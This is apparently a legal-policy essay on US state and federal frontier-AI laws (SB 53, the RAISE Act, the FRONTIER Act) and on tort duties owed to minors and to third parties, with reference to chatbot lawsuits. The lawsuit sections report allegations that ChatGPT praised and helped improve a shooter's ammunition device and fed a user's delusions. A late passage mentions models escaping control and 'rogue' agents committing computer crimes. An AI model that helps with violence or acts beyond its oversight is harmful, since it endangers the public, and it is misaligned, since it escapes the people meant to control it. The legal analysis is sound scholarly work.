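The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

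The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its tests for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its cybersecurity and its internal use of models. The law sets no minimum quality for any of them. According to the committee's analysis, developers must say "whether and how" they manage these risks.

A large developer violates the law if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its framework, fails to report a serious incident, or fails to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue, and a court can impose at most $1 million per violation.

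Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards only if a model can guide a complete novice through every step of making a new pathogen. Its new model cannot do that, but it gives a trained biologist a great deal of help with a known pathogen. The developer does not violate SB 53 if it releases the model without extra safeguards and publishes an accurate summary of its test.

A competitor promises that outside biologists will test each model for a month, but it releases one after three weeks because the results look reassuring. It has broken its framework and could owe $1 million, even though its model is probably much safer. The table shows how SB 1047 would have treated such conduct.

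| Conduct | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a weak framework and obeying it | Probably a failure to take reasonable care | No violation |
| Publishing a strong framework and cutting a promised test short | Evidence of carelessness, but not conclusive | Violation |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Prohibited | No violation unless the framework rules it out |
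| Keeping quiet about the theft of a model when nobody was hurt | Violation; report due within 72 hours | No violation |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. A developer can owe a penalty under SB 53 for a missing document, whereas SB 1047's civil penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Still, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that its main duties cover.

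A developer can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The competitor could therefore have avoided a violation by first shortening the test it had promised. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because, without it, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. The law does not prevent such cuts, but it makes them public, so journalists, customers and legislators can object.

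Anthropic also contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's attempt. That is an odd description of the final SB 1047, because a duty of reasonable care lets the developer choose its techniques. The bill did require an outside judgment on whether those techniques were good enough.

SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, where the legislature observes that collective safety will partly depend on developers taking it. The findings create no duty, but the law leaves other obligations intact, including those under negligence law. If the weak framework led to a disaster, the victims' families could still sue. As in *The T.J. Hooper*, they could point to precautions in other firms' published frameworks, such as testing how much a model helps trained biologists, not only novices. SB 53 may therefore raise the standard of care indirectly, though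 no court would apply it until people had been hurt.

### New York's two versions

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have barred a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

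Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also describes pressure from the technology industry. The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original article with a new one.

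| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Taking effect on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the main duties | Cost of the computing used in training | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No prohibition |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
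| Oversight | No dedicated office | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The 2027 penalty figures come from BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service. New York kept its shorter deadline for incident reports, whereas California allows 15 days unless lives are in imminent danger. New York also gave the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the new office might eventually specify what an adequate framework contains. The office would have a harder time using that power to ban a release, because the legislature removed the ban from the statute.

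Hochul had a point that "unreasonable risk" is vague, since it does not specify how many tests a company should run or what result should stop a release. But the replacement is not much more specific about safety, because each company supplies the details. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps "due care" only in a statement of the legislature's intent, in almost the same words as California's.

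Both states therefore dropped the limit on releasing dangerous models. The only remaining limits are those a developer writes into its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model above a certain danger threshold, releasing one is a violation, so a company that wants to stay free to release such models has a reason to leave that rule out.

### Audits in Illinois and at the White House

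When the California group reported in June 2025, legislators in New York and Illinois were considering annual outside audits. Illinois adopted them in SB 315, signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

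Audits address a practical weakness of SB 53. California's Attorney General has no routine way to check whether a developer followed its framework, and may have to rely on the company's own reports or a whistleblower. An auditor can read the test records. But if auditors measure a company against its own framework, they would catch a developer that stopped testing a week earlier than its framework required, yet approve one that followed a weak framework.

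Companies have made a similar promise to the federal government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they know the standards.

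### The FRONTIER Act's yardstick

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill (H.R. 9925), would go further than any of these laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members.

Its duties increase with a developer's size. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance with that framework. The spending test fits AI better than the revenue test in California's SB 53 because it would cover a start-up that has raised billions but sold little, which SB 53's main duties leave out. The framework would also have to meet minimum requirements set by a new official in the Commerce Department, so a very weak one might not be lawful. The official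 could raise the size and computing thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models became much cheaper to train.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department to report at least every six months on whether their precautions were good enough. The precautions would have to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking account of the probability and size of both. This would cover models used only internally as well as those released.

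Suppose a model would bring $200 billion of benefits and has a 1-in-200 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the model passes the bill's test. Now suppose a $1 billion precaution would reduce the chance of disaster to 1 in 1,000, which would cut the expected harm by $40 billion, to $10 billion. A developer that left out this precaution would be plainly negligent under Hand's formula, because $1 billion is far less than $40 billion, but its model would still pass the bill's test.

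The results differ because a claimant can apply Hand's formula to every precaution the developer left out, whereas the yardstick in effect tests only one, not having the model at all. Hand's formula also would not require a developer to give up $200 billion of benefits to avoid $50 billion of expected harm. But a stepladder without its two-dollar brace would pass the yardstick too, since ladders do far more good than harm.

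With these figures, the model would fail only if the chance of a $10 trillion disaster exceeded 2%. A more useful model could pass even if it were more dangerous.

The definition might be stricter in practice because it requires precautions "adequate to ensure" that benefits outweigh the risk. If the assessor's best estimate of expected harm were $50 billion but it could not rule out $300 billion, it might conclude that the requirement had not been met and recommend the $1 billion precaution after all. On this reading, the definition would restore some of SB 1047's early standard of reasonable assurance.

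The result would also depend on how assessors count benefits, which the bill does not explain. If the developer's previous model already provides $190 billion of the $200 billion, the new model would pass comfortably if assessors counted the total, but fail badly if they counted only the $10 billion it adds. Assessors would count a narrower range of harms, because catastrophic risk excludes everyday injuries. Even if a chatbot's help with schoolwork counted as a benefit, its harm to suicidal teenagers would not count against it.

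### What happens if a model fails

An assessor that found a company's precautions inadequate would recommend changes and send its report to the Commerce Department. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessor's report.

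The penalties, up to $1 million a day, apply if a company fails to hire an assessor, denies it access, or fails to file or publish reports, but not if the company fails the yardstick or rejects the assessor's advice. A company could therefore report honestly that it disagreed with its assessor and keep selling the model, unless the commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk and issued an emergency order. In this respect the yardstick is weaker than SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, which the Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce.

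Much would then depend on the assessors. Each developer would hire its own, which gives an assessor a reason not to be too demanding. But the Commerce Department could revoke an assessor's licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That is a strong incentive to report problems, and it would have to be the main one, because the bill gives assessors almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes.

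### Which state laws would survive

The bill would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. It is unclear whether a law from 2025 imposes "new" obligations, so a court might have to decide.

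States could still pass laws to protect minors from harm caused by AI, including laws on self-harm content, age checks and parental controls. They could also keep general laws that do not single out AI developers, which should preserve ordinary negligence claims. A state could require a company to take reasonable care that its chatbot does not harm minors, but could not require it to publish how it tests whether its models help with biological weapons.

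The clause does not seem to forbid states from imposing a bare duty to take reasonable care against catastrophes, without SB 1047's protocols and audits. Read literally, the bill would override states' mild disclosure laws but let states pass a stricter kind of law that Newsom and Hochul both rejected. The sponsors may not have intended this, although Trahan's office describes the clause as limited to the functions the bill takes over.

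### The bill's supporters, critics and prospects

Obernolte argues that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, defended the bill's focus on the few companies that build the most advanced models. Their case is good when the bill is compared with SB 53, because the federal bill adds audits, minimum requirements for frameworks and much larger penalties, and would require companies to report a stolen model even if nobody had been hurt.

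*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as a stand-alone part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June a safety group criticised an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The July bill would override them with no end date, so if its assessors proved too lenient, states could not respond by requiring better audits.

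The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Like KOSA and the KIDS Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

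## Who is owed the duty: minors, users and the public

KOSA would protect minors who use a platform. SB 1047 would have protected the public, including people who had never used a chatbot, from large-scale deaths and injuries that a covered model helped cause. In ordinary negligence cases, courts readily accept that a company owes some care to its customers, especially young ones, but they hesitate to find a duty to a stranger whom a customer attacks. If the child-safety duty works only because it protects children, it is a poor model for catastrophic risk.

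### Why children get special protection

One justification for a duty of care to children is their limited capacity to consent. Adults can usually accept a risk to themselves, so a company can argue that a man who watches videos until two in the morning has made his own choice. A child's choice counts for less, because children understand risks less well and find temptation harder to resist. Contract law lets minors cancel most agreements for this reason. Similarly, American landowners generally owe little to adult trespassers but must take reasonable care over hazards such as unguarded machinery if children are likely to come in and would not understand the danger.

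On this ground, strangers have an even stronger claim to the duty than children. The residents of a city attacked with a nerve agent never agreed to any risk and gained nothing from the attacker's use of a chatbot. The 14-year-old kept awake by autoplay at least chose to open the app, and her parents could have taken her phone away.

Governments also claim a special interest in children's welfare, which allows them to intervene where they would have to leave an adult alone. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a shopkeeper who had sold a 16-year-old sexual magazines that adults had a constitutional right to buy. To protect the public, the state relies on its general power over safety, which also supports building codes and quarantine. Preventing mass casualties is at least as good a reason to intervene as protecting children, but it gives a legislature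 less freedom to restrict what adults may read. A company could therefore have stronger free-speech objections to a catastrophic-risk duty than to a law confined to minors. The difference is limited, because laws confined to minors can also violate free-speech rights, as the Supreme Court found in 2011 when it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children.

The third justification is the relationship between a service and a young user it knows about. The service sets the terms, records what she does and can change her settings. Courts have long expected more of people in a position of control or trust, such as teachers. The common law gives great weight to the fact that a developer has no such relationship with a stranger on a train.

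### Responsibility for someone else's crime

People generally have no legal duty to control another person's conduct or to warn those it endangers. Someone who hears a stranger threaten to kill his wife, for example, has no legal duty to act. The rule can seem callous, but a general duty to prevent other people's crimes would have no obvious limit.

Courts make an exception if the defendant has a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim. The best-known example is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a university hospital in 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. She was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because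 he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her.

In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, the court held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Tarasoff was not a patient, but the therapists' relationship with their patient, Poddar, was enough to create the duty. The police owed her no duty, although they had held Poddar in custody, because her parents had not alleged a relationship that would create one.

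The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies argued that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The court replied that therapists need only exercise ordinary professional skill, and that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save.

*Tarasoff* left open whether foreseeability alone could create a duty to protect someone from a third person. The same court decided that it could not in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a suit by athletes whose coach had sexually abused them as teenagers. A claimant must first show a special relationship or another recognised source of the duty. Foreseeability can then only help a court decide whether to limit that duty. The sport's governing body owed the athletes a duty, but the US Olympic Committee did not, despite their age, because it had no special relationship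 with them.

A defendant whose own conduct creates the danger, however, can be liable even to a stranger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered prizes to listeners who found a disc jockey as he drove around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver, and the court held the station liable.

Courts have been less consistent when the danger is a deliberate crime. In a 1967 case that *Tarasoff* cites, the Veterans Administration sent a psychiatric patient to work on a farm without telling the farmer about his background. The patient borrowed a car and killed his own wife, and a federal court held the agency liable for her death. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), an information broker sold a man the workplace address of a woman he was stalking, and he shot her there. New Hampshire's highest court ruled that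 such brokers must take reasonable care in disclosing personal information to clients. But in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained guns a duty of care in marketing and distributing handguns. The court was concerned that thousands of victims could sue, and it considered the makers too remote from the crimes.

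A chatbot company is closer to the information broker, because it deals directly with users and can see what they ask for. The New York court's concern about numbers would still apply to a mass attack, which could have thousands of victims whom nobody could have identified beforehand.

### Suits over violence by chatbot users

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police, and she opened another account. In September the province sued the company (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). There are now 41 suits before a federal judge in California (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting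 lawsuits*). The plaintiffs, who include survivors and victims' families, allege that two employees considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for telling the police.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on *Tarasoff*. He argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied in November that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but the 1976 ruling based the duty on the therapist's relationship with the patient, and it drew on cases about hospitals and doctors treating infectious diseases. A court could extend it to a company that knows a great deal about a user and can close the user's account. It could also decline, because California's legislature has since put the duty into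 a statute that covers only therapists. Stacey's case is stronger than *Tarasoff* on one point, because the therapists in *Tarasoff* called the police beforehand and OpenAI did not.

In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, the law professor Lior (2026) favours a narrow duty for AI companies. She counts 29 American states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims and 17 more that allow them to. But she doubts that the staff who review conversations can predict violence, and she expects many false alarms.

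A simple example supports her concern. Suppose a company has 500 million users and 500 of them are planning a serious attack. A detector that caught 90% of the planners and wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users would flag 450 planners and about 500,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. This is a strong argument against making companies report every flag, but a much weaker one where a company's own reviewers have decided that a particular user is dangerous, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege. A duty that depends on knowledge might encourage companies to stop looking, but Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defence.

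She also thinks confidentiality is less of an obstacle for AI companies than for therapists. A 3 December ruling gives this view some support. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the federal law against disclosing users' electronic communications applies to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

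*Tarasoff* matters mainly for OpenAI's silence. ChatGPT's own replies support a separate argument. The magazine Mother Jones reported that the chatbot called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. If the plaintiffs prove this, they can argue that OpenAI's product increased the danger, as the radio station's contest did, and they may not need a special relationship. (Whether a user's crime breaks the chain of causation is a separate question.)

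*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses a British case in which a chatbot encouraged a man who planned to assassinate the Queen. Guards caught him on royal grounds with a crossbow, and the sentencing judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for his crime. Krook argues that a human who gave the same encouragement would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge did not consider whether the chatbot's maker was liable.

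OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. Corley's December order concerned only which chat logs the public may see. She had not yet ruled on the company's request to dismiss the suits.

Other cases are also at an early stage:

- **Florida State University.** A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has replied that free speech does not shield the company. No ruling appears to have followed.
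- **The Soelberg killings.** Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates blame ChatGPT for feeding his delusions. Adams's estate sued in a state court, which in February 2026 grouped the case with others against OpenAI, including suits by families of young users. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, where a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause the case in favour of the state suit, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Neither order decided whether OpenAI owed Adams a duty.
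- **An alleged stalker.** A woman suing anonymously says OpenAI flagged her ex-boyfriend for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and suspended his account, but restored it after staff reviewed his chats, which named people he was targeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and hand over his chat logs.
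- **North Carolina.** A more recent suit alleges that ChatGPT gave a woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

In the Soelberg case, the same conversations allegedly led to the deaths of Soelberg and his mother. Because Soelberg was a customer, his estate can argue that OpenAI owed him care as a user, but his mother's estate has to establish a duty to someone who was not using the product.

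### Creating the duty by statute

A legislature does not have to wait for judges to settle who is owed the duty. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, whether or not the victims had any relationship with the company. The Attorney General would have enforced the duty, so no victim would have had to show that the developer owed it to her personally.

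Statutes have required firms to protect the public for decades. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a model for Woods and Perrin's proposed duty on platforms, requires employers to protect the public as well as their staff, so far as is reasonably practicable. A builder whose loose scaffolding could fall on passers-by breaches this duty even if nobody is hurt. The US Clean Air Act requires firms that handle extremely hazardous substances to design and maintain safe plants and prevent accidental releases. Congress added that duty in 1990, six years after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people living nearby.

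These laws deal mostly with a firm's own accidents, so they fit a developer that loses control of a model better than one whose customer commits a crime. But Congress has also required companies to help prevent crimes by others. Banks must report suspicious transactions, for example, and explosives dealers must store their stock securely and report thefts.

A statute can create the missing duty, but it may not help victims get compensation. Neither the British Act's general duty nor the Clean Air Act's gives an injured neighbour a right to sue for its breach, so she is left with an ordinary negligence claim. American courts often let a claimant use the breach of a safety statute to help prove negligence, but usually only if she belongs to the group the statute was written to protect. A statute also cannot override a company's constitutional right to free speech.

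### How much depends on childhood

The case for rules that protect people from their own choices depends on those people being minors. If a law required platforms to switch off autoplay for adults, critics would object that adults may spend their time as they like. A catastrophic-risk duty does not face that objection, because it protects people from what others do. Neither Newsom, in vetoing SB 1047, nor Hochul, in objecting to the first version of the RAISE Act, argued that developers owe nothing to third parties.

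The basic justification for the child-safety model therefore does not depend on children. But the model relies on companies knowing their users, and a catastrophic-risk statute has to replace that knowledge with something else, such as a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities.

Current laws also leave a gap between the two groups. Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems, so a child-safety duty might have required OpenAI to respond to her more carefully, but it would not have been written to protect the people she shot. Eight deaths are too few to count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. Like Suzanne Adams, Van Rootselaar's victims have to rely on the common law.

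## Design features and model capabilities

To win under the common law, the people suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting have to show what the company did wrong. They could blame a design feature, which is a component the developer chose, such as ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Or they could blame a model capability, which is something the model can do whether or not anyone designed it to, such as suggest improvements to a weapon. Child-safety bills mostly regulate design features, while SB 1047 and the laws that followed it are mainly about capabilities. A duty built around design can therefore cover catastrophic risk only to the extent that companies choose what makes a model dangerous or the safeguards around it.

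### Why child-safety law targets design

In the United States, lawsuits against platforms over users' posts seldom succeed. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an internet company as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The First Amendment also protects many of the posts. If a girl develops an eating disorder after watching thousands of dieting videos, a suit over the videos will probably fail, but a suit over a slimming filter has a better chance because the company built the filter.

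The leading decision concerns a crash in Wisconsin in May 2017 that killed three young men. Their car reached 123 miles per hour and then ran off the road and hit a tree. Minutes before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displays the user's speed on a photo. Many users believed that the app rewarded them for reaching 100 miles per hour. Two of the families sued Snap for negligent design, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

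Judge Wardlaw (2021), in *Lemmon v. Snap*, reversed that decision for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. She reasoned that a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from a publisher's work of editing or removing users' posts. Snap could have met the duty without altering anyone's content. The families also alleged that Snap had ample warning, including news articles, an online petition and at least three earlier accidents. The court decided only that Section 230 did not block the claim, and sent the case back without deciding whether the filter had caused the crash.

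Wardlaw added in a footnote that the families could not blame Snap for publishing friends' photos of themselves speeding, even if those photos had encouraged the boys. EFF, the digital rights group, reads the decision as allowing suits over defective tools but not over the content people make with them. The law professor Eric Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, thought Section 230 would probably still apply whenever an alleged defect produces users' content, which he expected to be the case in most lawsuits. On either reading, the girl's family could sue over the slimming filter but would struggle to sue over the system that recommended the videos.

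### The social media trials

Trial judges have since had to assess platforms' features one at a time. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal suits against Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, allowed claims over weak parental controls, poor age checks and appearance-altering filters to proceed. She held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds, the lack of default limits on session length, and recommendation algorithms. Engineers had chosen all of these features, but her rulings depended on whether a company could fix the problem without changing how it published users' posts.

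Later rulings in the litigation were also split, and both sides appealed, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Three Ninth Circuit judges dismissed Meta's appeals as premature on 10 August in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* notes that the court could still decide later that Section 230 covers design claims.

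Juries first found against the companies in March 2026, when a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). A day later, on 25 March, a Los Angeles jury returned the first verdict in an individual user's suit, finding Meta and YouTube negligent in the "design or operation" of their platforms. The California state court judge had rejected strict product liability claims in 2023 but kept the negligence claims. Jurors also found that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff, a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). They awarded her $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000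 against YouTube (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and by mid-July both companies had appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

The Los Angeles verdict supports the design theory less strongly than it appears to. Jurors could have based it on the way the companies ran their platforms or on their alleged failure to warn users. The case went to trial on negligence, so the jury did not have to decide whether either platform was a defective product.

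Most of the later test cases have ended in settlements. In February Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the first school district's case in the companies' favour without a trial (Atkins 2026, *Social Media Cos. Must Face School In 1st Addiction MDL Trial*). All four companies had settled that case by late May, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026), which expected the next school district's trial in January 2027. On 2 November Snap became the last company to settle the second Los Angeles test case (CBS News 2026, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*).

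The largest settlement ended a federal trial that a group of states had brought against Meta in August. Meta will pay $12.19 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). It will also introduce time limits and curbs on push notifications (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). In 2023, Gonzalez Rogers had blocked private plaintiffs' claims over the lack of default time limits, so the states may have negotiated a remedy that other plaintiffs could not have won in court.

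### Chatbots as products

Section 230 probably protects chatbot companies less than companies that host users' content. Wardlaw noted that internet companies remain liable for content they create themselves, and a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. Free speech protections are the bigger obstacle for plaintiffs, so they still have a reason to sue over design rather than content.

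The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a companion character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

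Conway's distinction is easy to apply to age checks but harder to apply to a character's personality. If a character pleads with a lonely boy to stay, the plea is an expression, but the company chose how to train the model and what instructions to give the character. A court could reasonably treat the plea as expression or as a design choice.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued that August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they noted in their complaint that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This is a good argument under design-defect law because it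 identifies a safer design that the company already had. OpenAI has denied liability, partly on the ground that Adam got around its safeguards in breach of its terms.

A judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate *Raine* with 11 other suits but paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). No court appears to have decided since then whether ChatGPT is defective. Of the eight cases that the plaintiffs' lawyers described in their motion, only two involve minors, and one of the people who died was 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

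Eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states also describe the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as ways to make users dependent, much as earlier suits described social media features. A state can win by proving the safety claims were unfounded, without proving that any design was defective, so these suits may produce large penalties and few rulings on design.

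### What makes a capability different

An engineer can remove autoplay by changing some code, but no comparable edit removes a model's knowledge of virology. A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights until it predicts enormous amounts of text well, then trains it further to solve problems and follow instructions. The model's ability in virology develops from textbooks, research papers and general practice at reasoning, not from a component that someone wrote, and it depends on many of the same weights that the model uses for everything else.

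The same skill is often both useful and dangerous. A model that can work out why a cell culture keeps dying will help both a vaccine laboratory and someone trying to grow a lethal virus. Kitchen knives raise the same problem in product liability law. No court would call a knife defective for being sharp, because a blunt one would not do the job.

An AI developer also has to test a model to find out much of what it can do, whereas Snap knew that it had built a Speed Filter, whatever it thought about the consequences.

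A model's capabilities can be dangerous even when it has no customers. Kierans and colleagues argue that general-purpose models pose threats through their underlying capabilities, whatever their intended use. They say the danger begins during development, when a system might escape control or be stolen. They also warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally, where regulators cannot see them, for long periods and with broad permissions.

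Defective-design law fits these situations badly. Strict product liability generally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and a laboratory that keeps a model to itself does neither. Negligence law could still apply, but the careless act might be leaving the weights on a poorly protected server, which is a security failure, not a design defect. Kierans and colleagues draw on the example of nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm that other people cause if the operator's security was inadequate.

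Iowa's complaint, one of the new state suits, comes close to this kind of case. It has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to support their concerns about "rogue" agents committing computer crimes. If the Iowa count survives, a court may have to consider whether a developer tested a model carelessly, even if no user was harmed.

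The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems mainly according to what they are for, such as evaluating job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which depend on what the model can do. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. A regulator therefore does not have to find a faulty feature before the obligations for these models apply.

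### Which choices count as design

A workable test is whether the company could have chosen differently and still offered much the same product. The table applies this test to six choices a frontier developer makes.

| Choice | What the company controls | Design feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of past conversations | Whether to store them, and for how long | Yes |
| Tool access, such as a web browser | Which tools the model can use, and when a person must approve | Yes |
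| Misuse classifiers, programs that screen requests and replies | What they look for and how strict they are | Yes |
| Refusal training | The examples and methods, but not every resulting reply | Yes |
| Releasing the weights | Whether to publish, but nothing afterwards | No; a decision about distribution |
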